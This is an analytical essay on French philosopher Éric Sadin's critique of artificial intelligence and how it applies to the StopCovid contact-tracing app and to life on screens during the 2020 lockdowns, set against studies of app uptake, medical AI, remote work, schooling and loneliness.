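# Éric Sadin on COVID-19, contact-tracing apps and the move to screens in 2020

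## Who is Éric Sadin, and what had he argued before the pandemic?

Éric Sadin is a French writer and philosopher who has published critical essays on digital technology since 2009. His central claim is that computer systems, above all artificial intelligence (AI), are taking over decisions that people used to make for themselves and with one another. In 2020 he applied this critique to digital responses to the COVID-19 pandemic, including StopCovid, the French government's voluntary contact-tracing app, which recorded nearby phones and warned users if the owner of one tested positive. He also applied it to what he called generalised telesociability, the lockdown condition in which people met mainly through screens. That autumn he published *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* ("The Age of the Tyrant Individual"), about a disillusioned person, equipped with personal technology, who accepts no authority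 above their own view. He had already made most of his 2020 arguments about AI before the pandemic.

### From surveillance to artificial intelligence

Sadin came to digital technology through the arts. *Éric Sadin*, a biographical note from the Berlin cultural centre HKW, lists him as editor-in-chief from 1999 to 2003 of éc/artS, a journal on artistic practice and new technologies. Cortes (2020), who interviewed him for the Spanish daily El País, dates his interest to 1998, when internet use was becoming widespread. He shared the enthusiasm of the time and began to worry about surveillance later.

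That worry led to his first essay on the subject, *Surveillance globale* (2009), about databases, geolocation, biometrics and software that analyses behaviour. In *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin*, a scholarly study of Sadin's books as a whole, Pizarro Contreras (2021) finds that the essay already dealt with more than spying, because Sadin thought the new devices served to prevent deviant behaviour as well as detect it. *La Société de l'anticipation* (2011) was about prediction, and the fear that people would lose chance and surprise if machines could forecast their lives. *L'Humanité augmentée* (2013) dealt with systems that reason to some degree and so help run the world, and *La Vie algorithmique* (2015) with the mass capture of data to find correlations.

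*La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016) is the most historical of the books. It traces how California's counterculture turned to computing after its collective hopes collapsed around 1970, and developed into what Sadin calls technoliberalism, an economic order that uses digital technology to make every part of life a market. Pizarro Contreras's retelling runs from the Macintosh through the internet economy of the 1990s and the security drive after September 11, 2001, to the smartphone of 2007, which made it possible to sell people's smallest gestures.

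Sadin then published *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("Artificial Intelligence, or the Challenge of the Century") in 2018. Nearly all the theory he used in 2020 came from this book. His French publisher, L'échappée, says in its 2025 announcement of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* that each of his books with the house has sold more than 15,000 copies, and it singles out Latin America as a place where he is well known. That readership explains why so many of his pandemic remarks first appeared in Argentine newspapers.

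### What he took from Jacques Ellul

The title of Sadin's 2018 book borrows from *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, which the French thinker Jacques Ellul published in 1954. Ríos (2022), interviewing Sadin for the Argentine paper Perfil, suggests that he is Ellul's spiritual heir. Sadin inherits, in part, Ellul's political grievance that the post-war industrial complex had committed whole societies to enormous choices, for instance in armaments and atomic energy, without their members' informed consent.

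Sadin also follows Ellul on how people relate to machines. The philosopher Gilbert Simondon had pictured man as a mediator among technical objects. Carmona (2020), introducing an interview for Revista Ñ, the cultural magazine of the Buenos Aires daily Clarín, explains that for Ellul people submit to the machines' rhythm, and that Sadin thinks they now submit to the machines' orders too.

Sadin disagrees with Ellul about who controls technology. Ellul held that technique was autonomous, first of all from the economy and politics. Sadin told Carmona that this relatively autonomous field has disappeared, because economic interests now dictate which paths technology takes. Ellul's view leaves nobody in particular to blame, while Sadin's makes firms, engineers and ministers responsible. His calls to reject particular devices depend on the idea that people chose these technologies and others can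 therefore refuse them.

### How a verdict becomes an order

The theory starts from a change Sadin dates to around 2010. Until then, he says, digital tools stored, indexed and manipulated information. Since then they have also appraised reality by analysing situations, often in real time and faster than any person could, and revealing facts their users did not know. He gives the example of Waze, a navigation app that picks the best route across a city, in a Página/12 interview that the Brazilian institute IHU (2020) published in Portuguese translation.

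Sadin's next step uses an unusual definition of truth, which he distinguishes from exactness in the Revista Ñ interview. An exact statement is meant only to reproduce an objective state of affairs, while a truth, in his sense, calls for people to adjust their conduct to it as soon as someone utters it. He compares this to religious dogma, which both lays down how things are and demands obedience. Philosophers call speech that acts by being spoken "performative", and Díaz Rodríguez (2020), reviewing the Spanish edition of the 2018 book, highlights a line in which Sadin attributes a hidden performative side to every stated truth. In Sadin's view, AI has the power to state the truth, since it pronounces on how things are and its verdicts call for matching action. The book calls this "aletheic" power, from the Greek *aletheia*, truth as an unveiling.

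Sadin argued that, through these two steps together, technology that once helped people decide begins to make the decisions and give orders. He called this the "injunctive turn of technology" in an English-language interview with Jardinet (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, on the software developers' site DZone, and he considers it unique in human history.

Sadin's argument is weakest where it moves from appraisal to order. A weather forecast is also an appraisal, and many people ignore it. A verdict binds people only if something else leads them to follow it, such as habit, convenience, a bank's lending rules or a supervisor. Sadin introduces a second Greek term, "power-kairos", from the word for the opportune moment, to describe the industry's ambition to be at people's side continuously, so that a suggestion arrives just when they are about to act. This partly explains why people comply,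 but they can still ignore a well-timed suggestion. Díaz Rodríguez also finds the book's idea of truth very crude.

The claim of novelty is also too strong. Assembly lines set the pace of work long before software did, and Ellul was complaining about the cadence of machines in the 1950s. The narrower but still important change is that an instruction can now follow from a measurement of a particular worker or customer at a particular moment.

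### Incitement, prescription, coercion

Sadin ranks these orders by how forceful they are. The mildest is incitement, which aims to sell things, and his usual example is a sports coaching app that recommends a food supplement. He traces incitement to the iPhone and to apps that used a phone's location to send its owner to one place rather than another. Waze's route advice therefore counts as incitement too, although he mentioned the app to illustrate appraisal. Voice assistants and connected speakers came next. He also cites a connected mirror from L'Oréal that analyses the user's face and recommends a cosmetic or a rest in the mountains.

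At the prescriptive stage, which Sadin calls "imperative" in the Página/12 interview, a system makes a decision that affects a person's life. Banks and insurers use such systems to grant credit and set rates, and recruiters use them to pick candidates. Cortes opens the El País piece with a case Sadin uses to introduce the book. A woman applies for a job through the platform Pymetrics. She taps her phone when a red dot appears, sings a tune and spells out the alphabet for an animated penguin. Soon afterwards she gets a rejection notification, without having seen or spoken to anyone. Sadin objects that a candidate may stammer and still be perfectly fit for the job, or may answer slowly because she thinks before she speaks.

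Sadin finds coercion in the workplace, where sensors measure what employees do and a system works out their next movement and dictates it. He says Amazon's workers now take orders from signals instead of a boss, which reduces them to robots of flesh and blood. He told Cortes that this way of organising work troubles him more than the loss of jobs.

The scale is useful, though its degrees differ mostly in the consequences of refusing. A user can ignore a coaching app without consequence. A rejected loan applicant has nothing to obey or disobey, because it is the bank that follows the program's verdict. A warehouse worker follows the signal because an employer enforces it. In the two harsher degrees, then, the command comes from an institution that has decided to bind itself, or its staff, to a program's output. This supports Sadin's argument about private interests better than his claim that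 machines command. He also argues from cases without saying how common they are. Díaz Rodríguez and Andrada-Zurita (2023), in *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, another review of the book, both complain that it relies heavily on newspaper articles.

### Radical antihumanism

Sadin was already using the phrase "radical antihumanism" in a June 2017 interview with the Argentine newspaper Río Negro (2017), and it became the subtitle of the 2018 book. He uses it to describe a model of society that replaces human judgement, responsibility and fallibility with automated optimisation. He criticises engineers for treating as defects the things he thinks make a life human.

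In a passage that Díaz Rodríguez quotes, Sadin sets against this a humanism that lets each person express themselves fully in their work. Optimisation limits that expression by reducing a situation to what a program can encode, which leaves out much that human senses pick up and no mathematical model captures. It also relieves people of the burden of deciding. D'Addario (2020), presenting the book in Página/12, quotes Sadin's view that this burden was, until recently, the salt of life, because anyone who decides puts their own responsibility at stake.

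In a passage of the 2018 book that the French site À contretemps reproduces, Sadin argues that people would give up their autonomy because life is uncertain, every choice risks error, and AI promises relief from the resulting anguish. This is plausible, but it makes the label harder to defend. If the wish to escape uncertainty is as old and as human as he says, then machines that satisfy it serve a human need, and he needs to explain why autonomy should matter more than comfort. Pizarro Contreras similarly objects that Sadin never reconciles the autonomy he prizes with the appetite for ease he describes.

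Sadin applied the same reasoning to algorithmic governance, in which automated systems steer people and public affairs by analysing data and recommending or imposing actions. He told Jardinet that politicians want it for transport, education, justice and dealings between citizens and the administration, partly because it needs fewer staff. He compared them to the followers of the early nineteenth-century French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon, who dreamed of a sound administration of things. In his view, this would eliminate politics, which he understands as making uncertain choices after conflict and debate. A year before the pandemic, he also warned that medical systems praised for their diagnoses could prescribe treatment, which gave pharmaceutical groups a reason to pay for influence over them.

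### Why he thinks privacy is the wrong worry

Sadin began as a critic of surveillance, but by 2018 he thought it was the wrong target. In the book, he writes that the new systems aim to influence behaviour rather than watch it. He later used this distinction to criticise Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar known for the term "surveillance capitalism". He told Ríos in 2022 that surveillance means collecting information for disciplinary control, which only states do. The digital industry, he said, does not care whether it spies on people, but wants to enter into their daily conduct, generally with their consent.

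The distinction is less sharp than Sadin makes it, because the influence depends on watching people, even if watching is not the goal. A company that wants to guess someone's next purchase has to know about earlier ones. Sadin once made this point himself. In a two-part interview summarised on *Tous les articles par Sadin Eric*, a page of the French journal Multitudes, he described marketers who try to work out what consumers want from the digital traces they leave.

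Sadin's complaint about other critics of technology follows from this distinction. He says they rally to protect personal data and so reduce freedom to a private possession. In his view, they take no interest in how automated systems reorganise work and power, or in the narrow idea of usefulness that spreads with them. The passage comes from the 2018 book, but a reader could easily take it for a comment on contact-tracing apps, because D'Addario quoted it in September 2020 after months of public argument over them. Sadin had said much the same to Jardinet in February 2019, adding that removing bias from the systems, another popular cause, would not stop them from pronouncing truths for commercial ends.

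He has a point that much privacy campaigning is narrow, but he underrates the law that came out of it. Both reviewers fault him for attacking data-protection legislation without examining its ethical and political basis. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The examples in its preamble include online credit applications and electronic recruiting, the same two cases Sadin gives of prescription. His view of regulation is also unsettled. He told Carmona that it is naive to expect protection from lawmakers who write statutes to support the data economy, yet Díaz Rodríguez notes that Sadin calls in the book for legislation to ban these devices.

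### His interventions in 2020

The Buenos Aires publisher Caja Negra released the Spanish translation of Sadin's 2018 book in June 2020, and this prompted the summer interviews more than the epidemic did. In Revista Ñ and La Nación, Sadin repeated, at times almost word for word, what he had told Jardinet the year before about the degrees of command. The Revista Ñ interview hardly mentions the pandemic.

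- 24 May, Página/12: AI as an imposture, and the failure of digital systems in the face of the virus.
- 13 July, Clarín-Revista Ñ: the argument of the 2018 book and the debt to Ellul.
- 21 July, El País: automated hiring, the organisation of work, and medicine during the pandemic.
- 1 August, La Nación: the rhetoric around AI, with one answer on COVID-19 and the state of public hospitals, in an interview by Kukso (2020).
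- Autumn, Grasset (Paris): the book *L'Ère de l'individu tyran*, on the tyrant individual and the loss of a common world.

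## Why did Sadin distrust StopCovid and other digital remedies for the epidemic?

Sadin distrusted digital remedies because he thought the epidemic had discredited the belief behind them, that people can control events if they collect enough information. Only the outline of his objection to StopCovid itself is on record. In interviews in May and July 2020, he said much more about the wider use of digital technology in the health crisis, including some factual claims that can be checked.

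### A myth of control

Sadin made his broadest claim in the Página/12 interview of 24 May, which IHU carried in Portuguese. When the interviewer, Eduardo Febbro, suggested that AI and information technology had been useless in every phase of the crisis, Sadin agreed emphatically. Security agencies watch everything, he said, and people suppose that they hear of every event at once, yet the virus took all the powers by surprise. In his view, this ended a wish to control everything that had prevailed since the Second World War and that digital technology was meant to extend. He thought solutions came from paying attention to failings, and he wanted politics to deal with what people can observe now instead of promises about the future.

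Two months later he told Cortes that AI had not predicted the pandemic and that no alarm had sounded. He said the digital industry believed it had solved medicine's biggest problem, human error, but the pandemic had shown that medicine needed beds, space and equipment. He found it absurd to rank a doctor's twelve years of study below a machine that doctors do not program. He accepted that people and machines still complemented each other in 2020, but expected this to change within five years.

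### How an alert reached a phone

Scientists developed contact-tracing apps to warn people faster. In *StopCovid ou encore ?*, Hoang (2023) recalls the project as a former member of the Conseil scientifique, the panel that advised the French government on the epidemic. In March 2020, he writes, modellers at Oxford concluded that the usual methods took about three days to notify an infected person's contacts, which was too late to stop them passing the virus on. An app could notify them at once. A few private firms in France briefly imagined tracking individuals' locations in real time to isolate them, but the authorities immediately dismissed the idea. The plan that the government made public on 8 April was voluntary, according to *StopCovid*, published that day by the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du médecin (2020).

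StopCovid used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal that lets phones detect each other without recording where they are. Suppose two strangers with the app sit side by side on a train for twenty minutes. Each phone broadcasts a temporary code, which it gets from a central server and replaces every fifteen minutes, and stores the codes it picks up. Some days later one passenger tests positive and gets a code with her result. She chooses to enter it in the app, and her phone sends the server the codes it has collected, including her neighbour's. His phone regularly checks with the server whether any of its own codes have been reported. Because one has, the app notifies him that he has been near an infected person, without saying who or where, and advises him to isolate, watch for symptoms and contact a doctor.

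The central server was the contentious part. On 10 April Google and Apple announced a rival system in which the server only passes on codes from infected users and each phone looks for matches itself. Hoang says the health authorities had thirty minutes' warning. France kept its own design for reasons of sovereignty. Britain also began with a central server but abandoned it in June.

The alert belongs at the mild end of Sadin's scale of command, since the man on the train could ignore it without penalty. But it fits poorly with what Sadin calls incitement, because it sold nothing and the health ministry controlled it. It is closer to AI's power to state the truth, even though StopCovid was a simple matching program, because the man learned from it something he could not have known otherwise and what to do about it.

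A coercive version was also conceivable. In *Un nouvel ensemble numérique pour lutter contre le SARS-CoV-2* (October 2020), the Conseil scientifique COVID-19 recommended relaunching StopCovid with new services but keeping it voluntary. One member, the immunologist Jean-Laurent Casanova, dissented and wanted digital tracing to be compulsory in public places for everyone with a smartphone.

### The arguments before the launch

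Supporters of the app pointed to the risk of a second wave. In a late April op-ed in Le Monde (2020), a group of scientists and health professionals estimated that only about 5 per cent of the French population would have caught the virus by 11 May, when the lockdown was due to end. Nearly everyone would still be vulnerable, so they argued that the country needed a way to achieve the effects of a lockdown without imposing one. They thought the app indispensable because it could trace the contacts of every detected case at once, which human tracers could not do. They presented it as one part of a national strategy, a much more modest role than the total control Sadin was attacking.

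The campaign against StopCovid went beyond personal data, although Sadin complained that critics of technology care about nothing else. On 14 April the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net sent members of Parliament a summary of its objections, which the collective Un regard de côté (2020) reprinted in *Sélection d'articles et de tribunes sur la crise sanitaire actuelle*. The group argued that the app would be useless and dangerous to freedom, and might even make the health situation worse. It urged the state to stop putting people and money into the project because other needs were more urgent, a point close to Sadin's remark about beds and equipment. The argument about money was weak, since the researchers and companies that built the app worked on it without pay.

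A week later, Bonnetain, Canteaut and colleagues (2020) explained to non-specialists in *Le traçage anonyme, dangereux oxymore* why "anonymous tracing" was a contradiction in terms. In one of their scenarios, an employer switches on a spare phone only while interviewing a candidate. If that phone later receives an alert, the employer knows the candidate was infected and can hire someone else. Better encryption would not prevent this, because the employer learns of the infection from the alert itself.

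Parliament approved StopCovid on 27 May. Le Quotidien du médecin reported that, in the debate, the conservative senator Bruno Retailleau wanted to give a French app a chance against the American technology giants, while Damien Abad, who led the same party in the National Assembly, called the app stillborn and a step towards an Orwellian society. The Socialist senator Jérôme Durain came closest to Sadin's position when he criticised a faith in technology that verged on "technological solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as if they only needed a technical fix.

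### Was it naive to trust the safeguards?

In the July 2020 interview with Carmona, Sadin was speaking of technology in general when he called faith in regulation naive and accused politicians of culpable submission to the technology industry. StopCovid is an awkward case for him because the government refused the industry's system and built its own under public control.

On paper, StopCovid had substantial safeguards. According to the Conseil scientifique, a decree limited use of the data to alerting contacts, the data had to be deleted after fourteen days, the source code was published, and three separate institutions shared the key to the server. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, gave opinions on the project in April and May and inspected the app after its release.

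In June Gaëtan Leurent, a cryptographer who had co-written the paper on anonymous tracing, discovered that StopCovid sent the server every contact an infected user's phone had recorded. The government had said the app would send only risky contacts, meaning those within a metre for fifteen minutes. The CNIL issued a public formal notice in July and closed the case in September, after the ministry had made corrections. The regulator therefore had real power, but an outside researcher had exposed the fault.

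Other evidence is more favourable to Sadin. In slides for a panel discussion, Cortier (2021), who also co-wrote that paper, describes a safeguard called a mixnet. Several independent servers would each receive part of an infected user's contact list and shuffle it before passing it on, so that the central server could not tell who had met whom. Nobody built the mixnet, yet the CNIL wrote in its opinion that tracing the contacts back was impossible. Cortier asked whether the authority had known that the mixnet was missing or had been misinformed.

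The app's purpose also changed. In October 2020 the Conseil scientifique stated that StopCovid's design prevented it from becoming anything other than an alert tool, and that nobody could use it to enforce restrictions on liberty. In 2021 its successor began to store the vaccination and test certificates that people had to show to enter restaurants and other venues. Paper certificates were valid too, and this function did not depend on the contact records. Still, a change in the law had made the assurance obsolete in less than a year, which supports Sadin's distrust of legislators better than any argument he gave Carmona.

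Hoang shares Sadin's anger at private power but draws the opposite conclusion about law. He complains that Google and Apple acted as the world's chief epidemiologists, even deciding that ten minutes counted as a risky exposure. He blames this on a lack of regulation, and thinks the two European laws of 2022 on digital markets and services have partly corrected it.

### Few downloads and fewer alerts

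StopCovid's record was poor from the start:

- 2 June 2020: the app becomes available.
- 22 June: it has 1.8 million downloads. At about this date the government reports that 68 users have declared a positive test and 14 people have received an alert.
- Mid-October: it has about 2.6 million downloads and has sent fewer than 500 alerts.
- 22 October: the government relaunches it as TousAntiCovid, with local information and daily case figures.

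Two days before the relaunch, the Conseil scientifique reported that use of the app was growing with the epidemic. Users were declaring positive tests at sixty times the early July rate, and the app was sending as many alerts in a day as it had in all of June and July, but both increases were from very small numbers.

Low uptake explains much of StopCovid's failure, because an alert requires both people to have the app. If users mix at random with everyone else, the share of encounters an app can detect is roughly the square of its share of the population. StopCovid's downloads equalled about 4 per cent of the French population, which would cover about one encounter in 600. An app with 28 per cent would cover about one in 13.

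An app could detect an encounter and still send no alert, as early figures from Switzerland show. According to the Conseil scientifique, 18.5 per cent of the Swiss population had downloaded the country's app by the end of August 2020. Of 8,522 people who tested positive over about six weeks, 19 per cent received a code for the app, and 1,054 codes were entered, so only about one case in eight set off the alert process.

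Hoang doubts the popular explanation that the French distrusted the state or disliked the central server. He thinks users saw too little benefit, few infected people wanted to tell those they might have infected, and few contacts were willing to isolate as a precaution. The national audit office found a similar reluctance in 2022, when the health insurance system sent text messages asking infected people to list their contacts online. Nearly 90 per cent listed nobody, and telephone calls got better results.

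This evidence partly supports Sadin and partly contradicts him. Hoang concludes that no digital tool got people to break chains of transmission without human help. He praises COVISAN, a Paris hospital scheme in which staff met patients in person and helped them isolate according to their circumstances, although it was expensive. Sadin recommended similar attention to particular situations. But his theory also predicts that people will act on automated verdicts, and most French people declined to receive them.

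### What the British app achieved

Evidence from England and Wales suggests that a contact-tracing app could win enough users to be useful at the right moment, although Hoang writes that no country's app did. The English and Welsh app launched in September 2020 on the Google and Apple system, after a trial of an earlier version on the Isle of Wight. The Conseil scientifique cited the trial as encouraging because 38 per cent of islanders downloaded the app and the island's reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, went from third highest among 150 English areas to twelfth lowest. But a single island with extra testing and publicity is weak evidence, and the national launch allowed a much better test.

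*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the period from the app's launch to the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people, 28 per cent of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million alerts. Around 6 per cent of those alerted later developed symptoms and tested positive. This was similar to the rate among contacts found by human tracers, so the app was identifying people at real risk.

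The researchers estimated the app's effect in two ways. They first used a model that combined the number of alerts, the share of recipients who were infected and assumptions about how many stayed at home, which gave about 284,000 cases averted. They also compared neighbouring local authorities that were similar except in their levels of app use, which gave about 594,000. The gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the size of the effect is. The model depends on how well people obeyed the advice, and people in areas with more users may also have been more careful in other ways. Several of the researchers had advised on the app. Still, both methods found a substantial benefit, and a later study of the app's first year estimated about a million cases averted.

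Sadin could not have known this in May 2020, when the British app was only on trial, but it rules out the claim that digital tools were useless in every phase. That claim was already false in May, because Chinese scientists had put the virus's genome online in January 2020, and laboratories elsewhere had used the sequence to design tests and vaccines within days, before they had a sample of the virus.

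### Did nothing give warning?

Sadin was wrong to say that no alarm sounded. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans news and other online reports for signs of disease, flagged a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. BlueDot, a Toronto company that combines similar software with human analysts, alerted its clients the next day. In January its researchers used airline data to list the cities most likely to receive infected travellers, and Bangkok was near the top. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January.

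These systems did less than their admirers later suggested, saving hours or days at most. They picked up reports that existed only because doctors in Wuhan had already noticed unusual patients. HealthMap rated the event three out of five for seriousness, and on the same night an epidemiologist at ProMED, an email service run by specialists, was preparing a fuller warning by hand.

France began its first lockdown on 17 March, eleven weeks after those alerts, so detecting the virus a few days earlier would hardly have mattered. Sadin was right that the virus caught governments unprepared, but his explanation, that information systems failed, is doubtful because governments had the information and were slow to act on it. His mention of security agencies adds to the confusion, since governments did not build those agencies' systems to detect a new disease.

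### Scans, drugs and beds

Sadin's scepticism about medical AI holds up better. In 2020 researchers rushed to build programs that would diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans*. They found 2,212 papers published between January and early October 2020 and narrowed them to 62 that met basic standards of relevance and reporting. None of the 62 described a model fit for clinical use.

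Many of these programs had been trained on poor data. Some developers took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from children aged one to five, so a program could score well just by telling children from adults. Others combined public collections without realising that the collections overlapped, so they tested their programs on scans already used in training. These were in a sense human errors, which Sadin said the industry claimed to have removed from medicine.

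The review covered only imaging, though, and AI did better in the search for drugs. In February 2020 researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Confirming this took large trials with thousands of patients in ordinary clinical care, which found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients.

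Sadin was right about beds. France had a little over 5,000 intensive-care beds before the epidemic, and in early April 2020, as the government was announcing StopCovid, more than 7,000 COVID-19 patients were in intensive care. Hospitals coped by converting other wards, postponing operations and moving patients between regions. No app could have treated those patients, but StopCovid's supporters wanted to reduce the number of people who would need a bed in the next wave, which more beds would not have done.

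## What did Sadin think was lost when work, school and social life moved to screens?

Lockdown brought far more digital technology into French homes than StopCovid did. Sadin thought this shift deprived people of each other's physical presence and gave software more chances to guide them. He made most of this argument later. His interviews with Página/12 and El País in May and July 2020 were about the failure of digital systems and hardly touched on remote life. His fullest account dates from 13 June 2022, when Carmona (2022) interviewed him again for Revista Ñ.

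### Pixel masks

Sadin told Carmona that the pandemic had forced people to work, study, attend cultural events and talk to each other online, and that the screen had become the main place where people met. Their faces on it were "pixel masks", which provided the social distance the virus required. He calls this condition generalised telesociability, and a chapter of his book *La Vie spectrale* (2023) is named after it.

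Sadin described lockdown as a "biopolitical" event, a term associated with the philosopher Michel Foucault for power over the bodies and health of a population. The state had confined people to their homes. Sadin thought living through screens was also a psychological shock that left people disoriented, because nothing could be less natural.

For many, he added, it only confirmed a state they were already in. He blamed economic forces that had been out of control for decades and had produced what he calls collective isolation, in which people live side by side, and connected, without a shared world. His autumn 2020 book also places the causes before the pandemic. Its Spanish translation, *La era del individuo tirano* (Sadin, 2022), begins with the WikiLeaks disclosures and the rise of Facebook in 2010. Ouellet (2023), in *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d’Éric Sadin*, sums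 up the thesis as a break in civilisation that digitisation set off and the pandemic consolidated.

The two parts of this account are in tension. If people had already lost their shared world, they had less to lose in lockdown, yet lockdown could only have come as a great shock if a good deal of ordinary contact had survived until March 2020.

Sadin also exaggerates how far screens replaced other company. In *Le numérique au centre de nos vies confinées*, a CNRS Le Journal interview from the first lockdown, the sociologists Olivier Martin and Éric Dagiral pointed out that the French had not become *hikikomori*, the Japanese word for recluses who deal with others almost entirely online. Someone confined with a partner and two children had plenty of company at home, though someone living alone might well have been able to meet people only on a screen.

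### From remote life to algorithmic governance

Sadin's argument that remote life extends algorithmic governance starts with the smartphone. In the introduction to *La Vie spectrale*, which he wrote three years after the first lockdown, he compares apps to the ghost in *Hamlet*, who appears to the prince and sends him off to act. The Spanish edition, *La vida espectral* (Sadin, 2024), dates the start of this guidance to 9 January 2007, when Steve Jobs presented the iPhone. From then on, he argues, people carried guides that could point out the best thing to do in any situation. The industry wanted this guidance to be continuous, but people kept looking away from their phones, so specialised teams worked on closing the gaps. The pandemic then closed them by chance.

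This part of Sadin's case is a plausible argument. Software can only advise people while they are using it, and lockdown greatly increased the time they spent using it. In early May 2020, 449 of the 2,000 people in a survey by Santé publique France (2020), the national public health agency, spent more than seven hours of their free time a day on screens. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 24 did.

Sadin told Sarchman (2024), in another Revista Ñ interview, that fitting life to the screen creates systems that suggest actions, take over decisions and anticipate desires, but he only asserts this. A shopping site does some of these things, but a video call with a grandmother carries the conversation without recommending anything. To show that lockdown extended algorithmic governance, he would need evidence that people took more automated advice, and time spent on screens is a poor measure of that.

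He could have made a stronger case by pointing to the records that remote life creates. Nobody logs who spoke to whom in an office, but a company that meets online has a list of every meeting and everyone in it. An employer can analyse that list, and the best studies of remote work in 2020 relied on such records.

### Did the virus weaken digital power or extend it?

In May 2020 Sadin thought the epidemic had destroyed the myth of digital mastery and reduced the digital industry's sense of limitless power to nothing, as he told Febbro in the Página/12 interview that IHU republished. By 2023 he thought the epidemic had given the industry something it had long wanted.

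These readings are compatible if they concern different things. The virus may have discredited grand promises about AI while making people more dependent on ordinary software. An industry can fail to foresee a virus and still profit from the lockdown. Zoom, the video-call company, went from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020.

But Sadin later contradicted the strong form of his first claim, that digital technology was useless in every phase of the crisis. In 2022 he credited pixel masks with providing the distance that the virus required, which means that digital technology helped slow the epidemic by letting people stay apart. He also told Cortes in July 2020 that the pandemic had brought a story to its end. This was wrong as a forecast about the power of the digital industry, and his later books explain why.

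### What happened to work

Sadin told Cortes that work is collective by nature, because several people decide together and draw on different opinions. Researchers soon had data on how remote work affected this collaboration.

DeFilippis, Impink and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborating During Coronavirus*, studied the email and calendar records of 3.1 million people at more than 21,000 firms in sixteen large cities, in the eight weeks before and after each city's lockdown. People attended about 13 per cent more meetings, but the meetings were 20 per cent shorter, so total meeting time fell. The working day grew by 48 minutes, but the researchers measured it from the first email or meeting to the last, so a parent who stopped for three hours to teach a child and answered messages at night would appear to have worked longer.

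*The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (2022), by Yang, Holtz and colleagues, is closer to Sadin's concern. They followed 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States through the first half of 2020. Some had worked remotely before the pandemic, which let the researchers separate the effect of remote work from the other changes that spring. The share of collaboration time that employees spent with colleagues outside their usual groups fell by about a quarter. Employees also talked less in real time and sent more written messages. This supports Sadin, because they spent a smaller share of their time with the colleagues most likely to bring in a different opinion. However, the study covers one company in an emergency, and it did not measure whether decisions got worse.

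Much of the loss may come from never meeting in person. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, ran a randomised trial with 1,612 employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com. Half could work from home two days a week, and the others came in every day. After six months, a third fewer people had resigned in the hybrid group. Performance reviews over the next two years showed no difference between the groups. Sadin does not account for this result, since he treats screens as something that happens to people and pays little attention to how much of remote life they might choose to keep.

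France has kept a moderate amount of remote work. *Quel avenir pour le télétravail*, a note from the French employment observatory OEFC, reports that 3 per cent of employees regularly worked from home in February 2020 and nearly 40 per cent did so daily in the first lockdown. Remote work had begun to decline by that autumn. Richer (2020), in *Déconfiner le télétravail*, a paper for the think tank Terra Nova, reported that travel fell by only 33 per cent in the second lockdown, against 63 per cent in the first. Part of the difference is due to schools staying open the second time. Dares, the labour ministry's statistics department, found that 26 per cent of employees worked from home at least occasionally in 2023, compared with 9 per cent in 2019. Insee, the national statistics institute, found that just over a fifth of private-sector employees worked from home in the first half of 2024, for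 about two days a week on average.

Even at the peak, then, most French employees did not work remotely. They were on furlough or went on stocking shelves, cleaning wards and packing parcels. Ouellet complains that social classes are missing from Sadin's analysis in his next book, *Faire sécession* (2021), and the complaint applies here too. Managers and office staff were the ones who moved to screens, while supermarket cashiers in April 2020 had too much physical contact with other people.

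### What happened to schoolchildren

The evidence on schools is the strongest support for Sadin's view that presence matters. The Netherlands closed its schools for eight weeks in spring 2020, and pupils sat national tests shortly before and after. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021), in *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared the results of about 350,000 primary pupils with those of earlier years. Pupils had lost about three percentile points, or a fifth of a school year's learning, which is roughly the share of the year that schools were closed. They had therefore learned almost nothing at home, even though the Netherlands had some of the best home internet connections in the world. The loss was up to 60 per cent larger among children whose parents had little education.

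The study can't show how much of this was due to screens, because parents were also working or worried, and some children had no quiet room. A child who got no help at home would probably have struggled with paper worksheets too. The damage was also partly reversible. Seven-year-olds' scores on the French education ministry's tests had dropped by September 2020, but a year later they were mostly back to their 2019 level.

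Outside lessons, screens did children some good. Université Paris 8's *Les écrans chez les enfants* (2020) presents a survey by Catherine Dessinges and Orélie Desfriches Doria of French families during the first lockdown. Children aged six to twelve averaged seven hours a day on screens, which would alarm Sadin. But the children also found new ways to be with friends and relatives, and the researchers concluded that screens had made daily life less difficult for families.

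### Did people become lonelier?

In France, 14 per cent of the population were isolated in January 2020 and 24 per cent a year later, according to the research centre Crédoc, with larger increases among people on low incomes. Crédoc counts people as isolated if they never or very rarely meet relatives, friends, neighbours, colleagues or fellow members of an association in person, so distancing rules were bound to raise the figure.

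People lost a lot of in-person contact, but their loneliness rose only slightly on average. *Loneliness before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ernst, Niederer and colleagues, 2022) found this by combining 34 studies that had questioned people both before and during the pandemic. Calls and messages are one likely reason the increase was so small, though people also had their households and knew that everyone else was in the same position.

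Sadin was right that some isolation came before the virus. Just before it arrived, one person in seven was isolated, according to Crédoc's measure. But lockdown did not leave people permanently isolated. By 2023 the figure in the same series of surveys was back to about 12 per cent.

### The July 2020 forecast

In his interview with Cortes, Sadin expected the way people and machines complemented each other to change within five years. He also said that humans were in control of automated hiring for now, but that this could change in three years.

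The deadline for the hiring prediction would have been July 2023. That month, New York City began enforcing a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools, so employers were clearly using them. But employers still chose the tools and decided what to do with the results, which makes it hard to say that humans had lost control.

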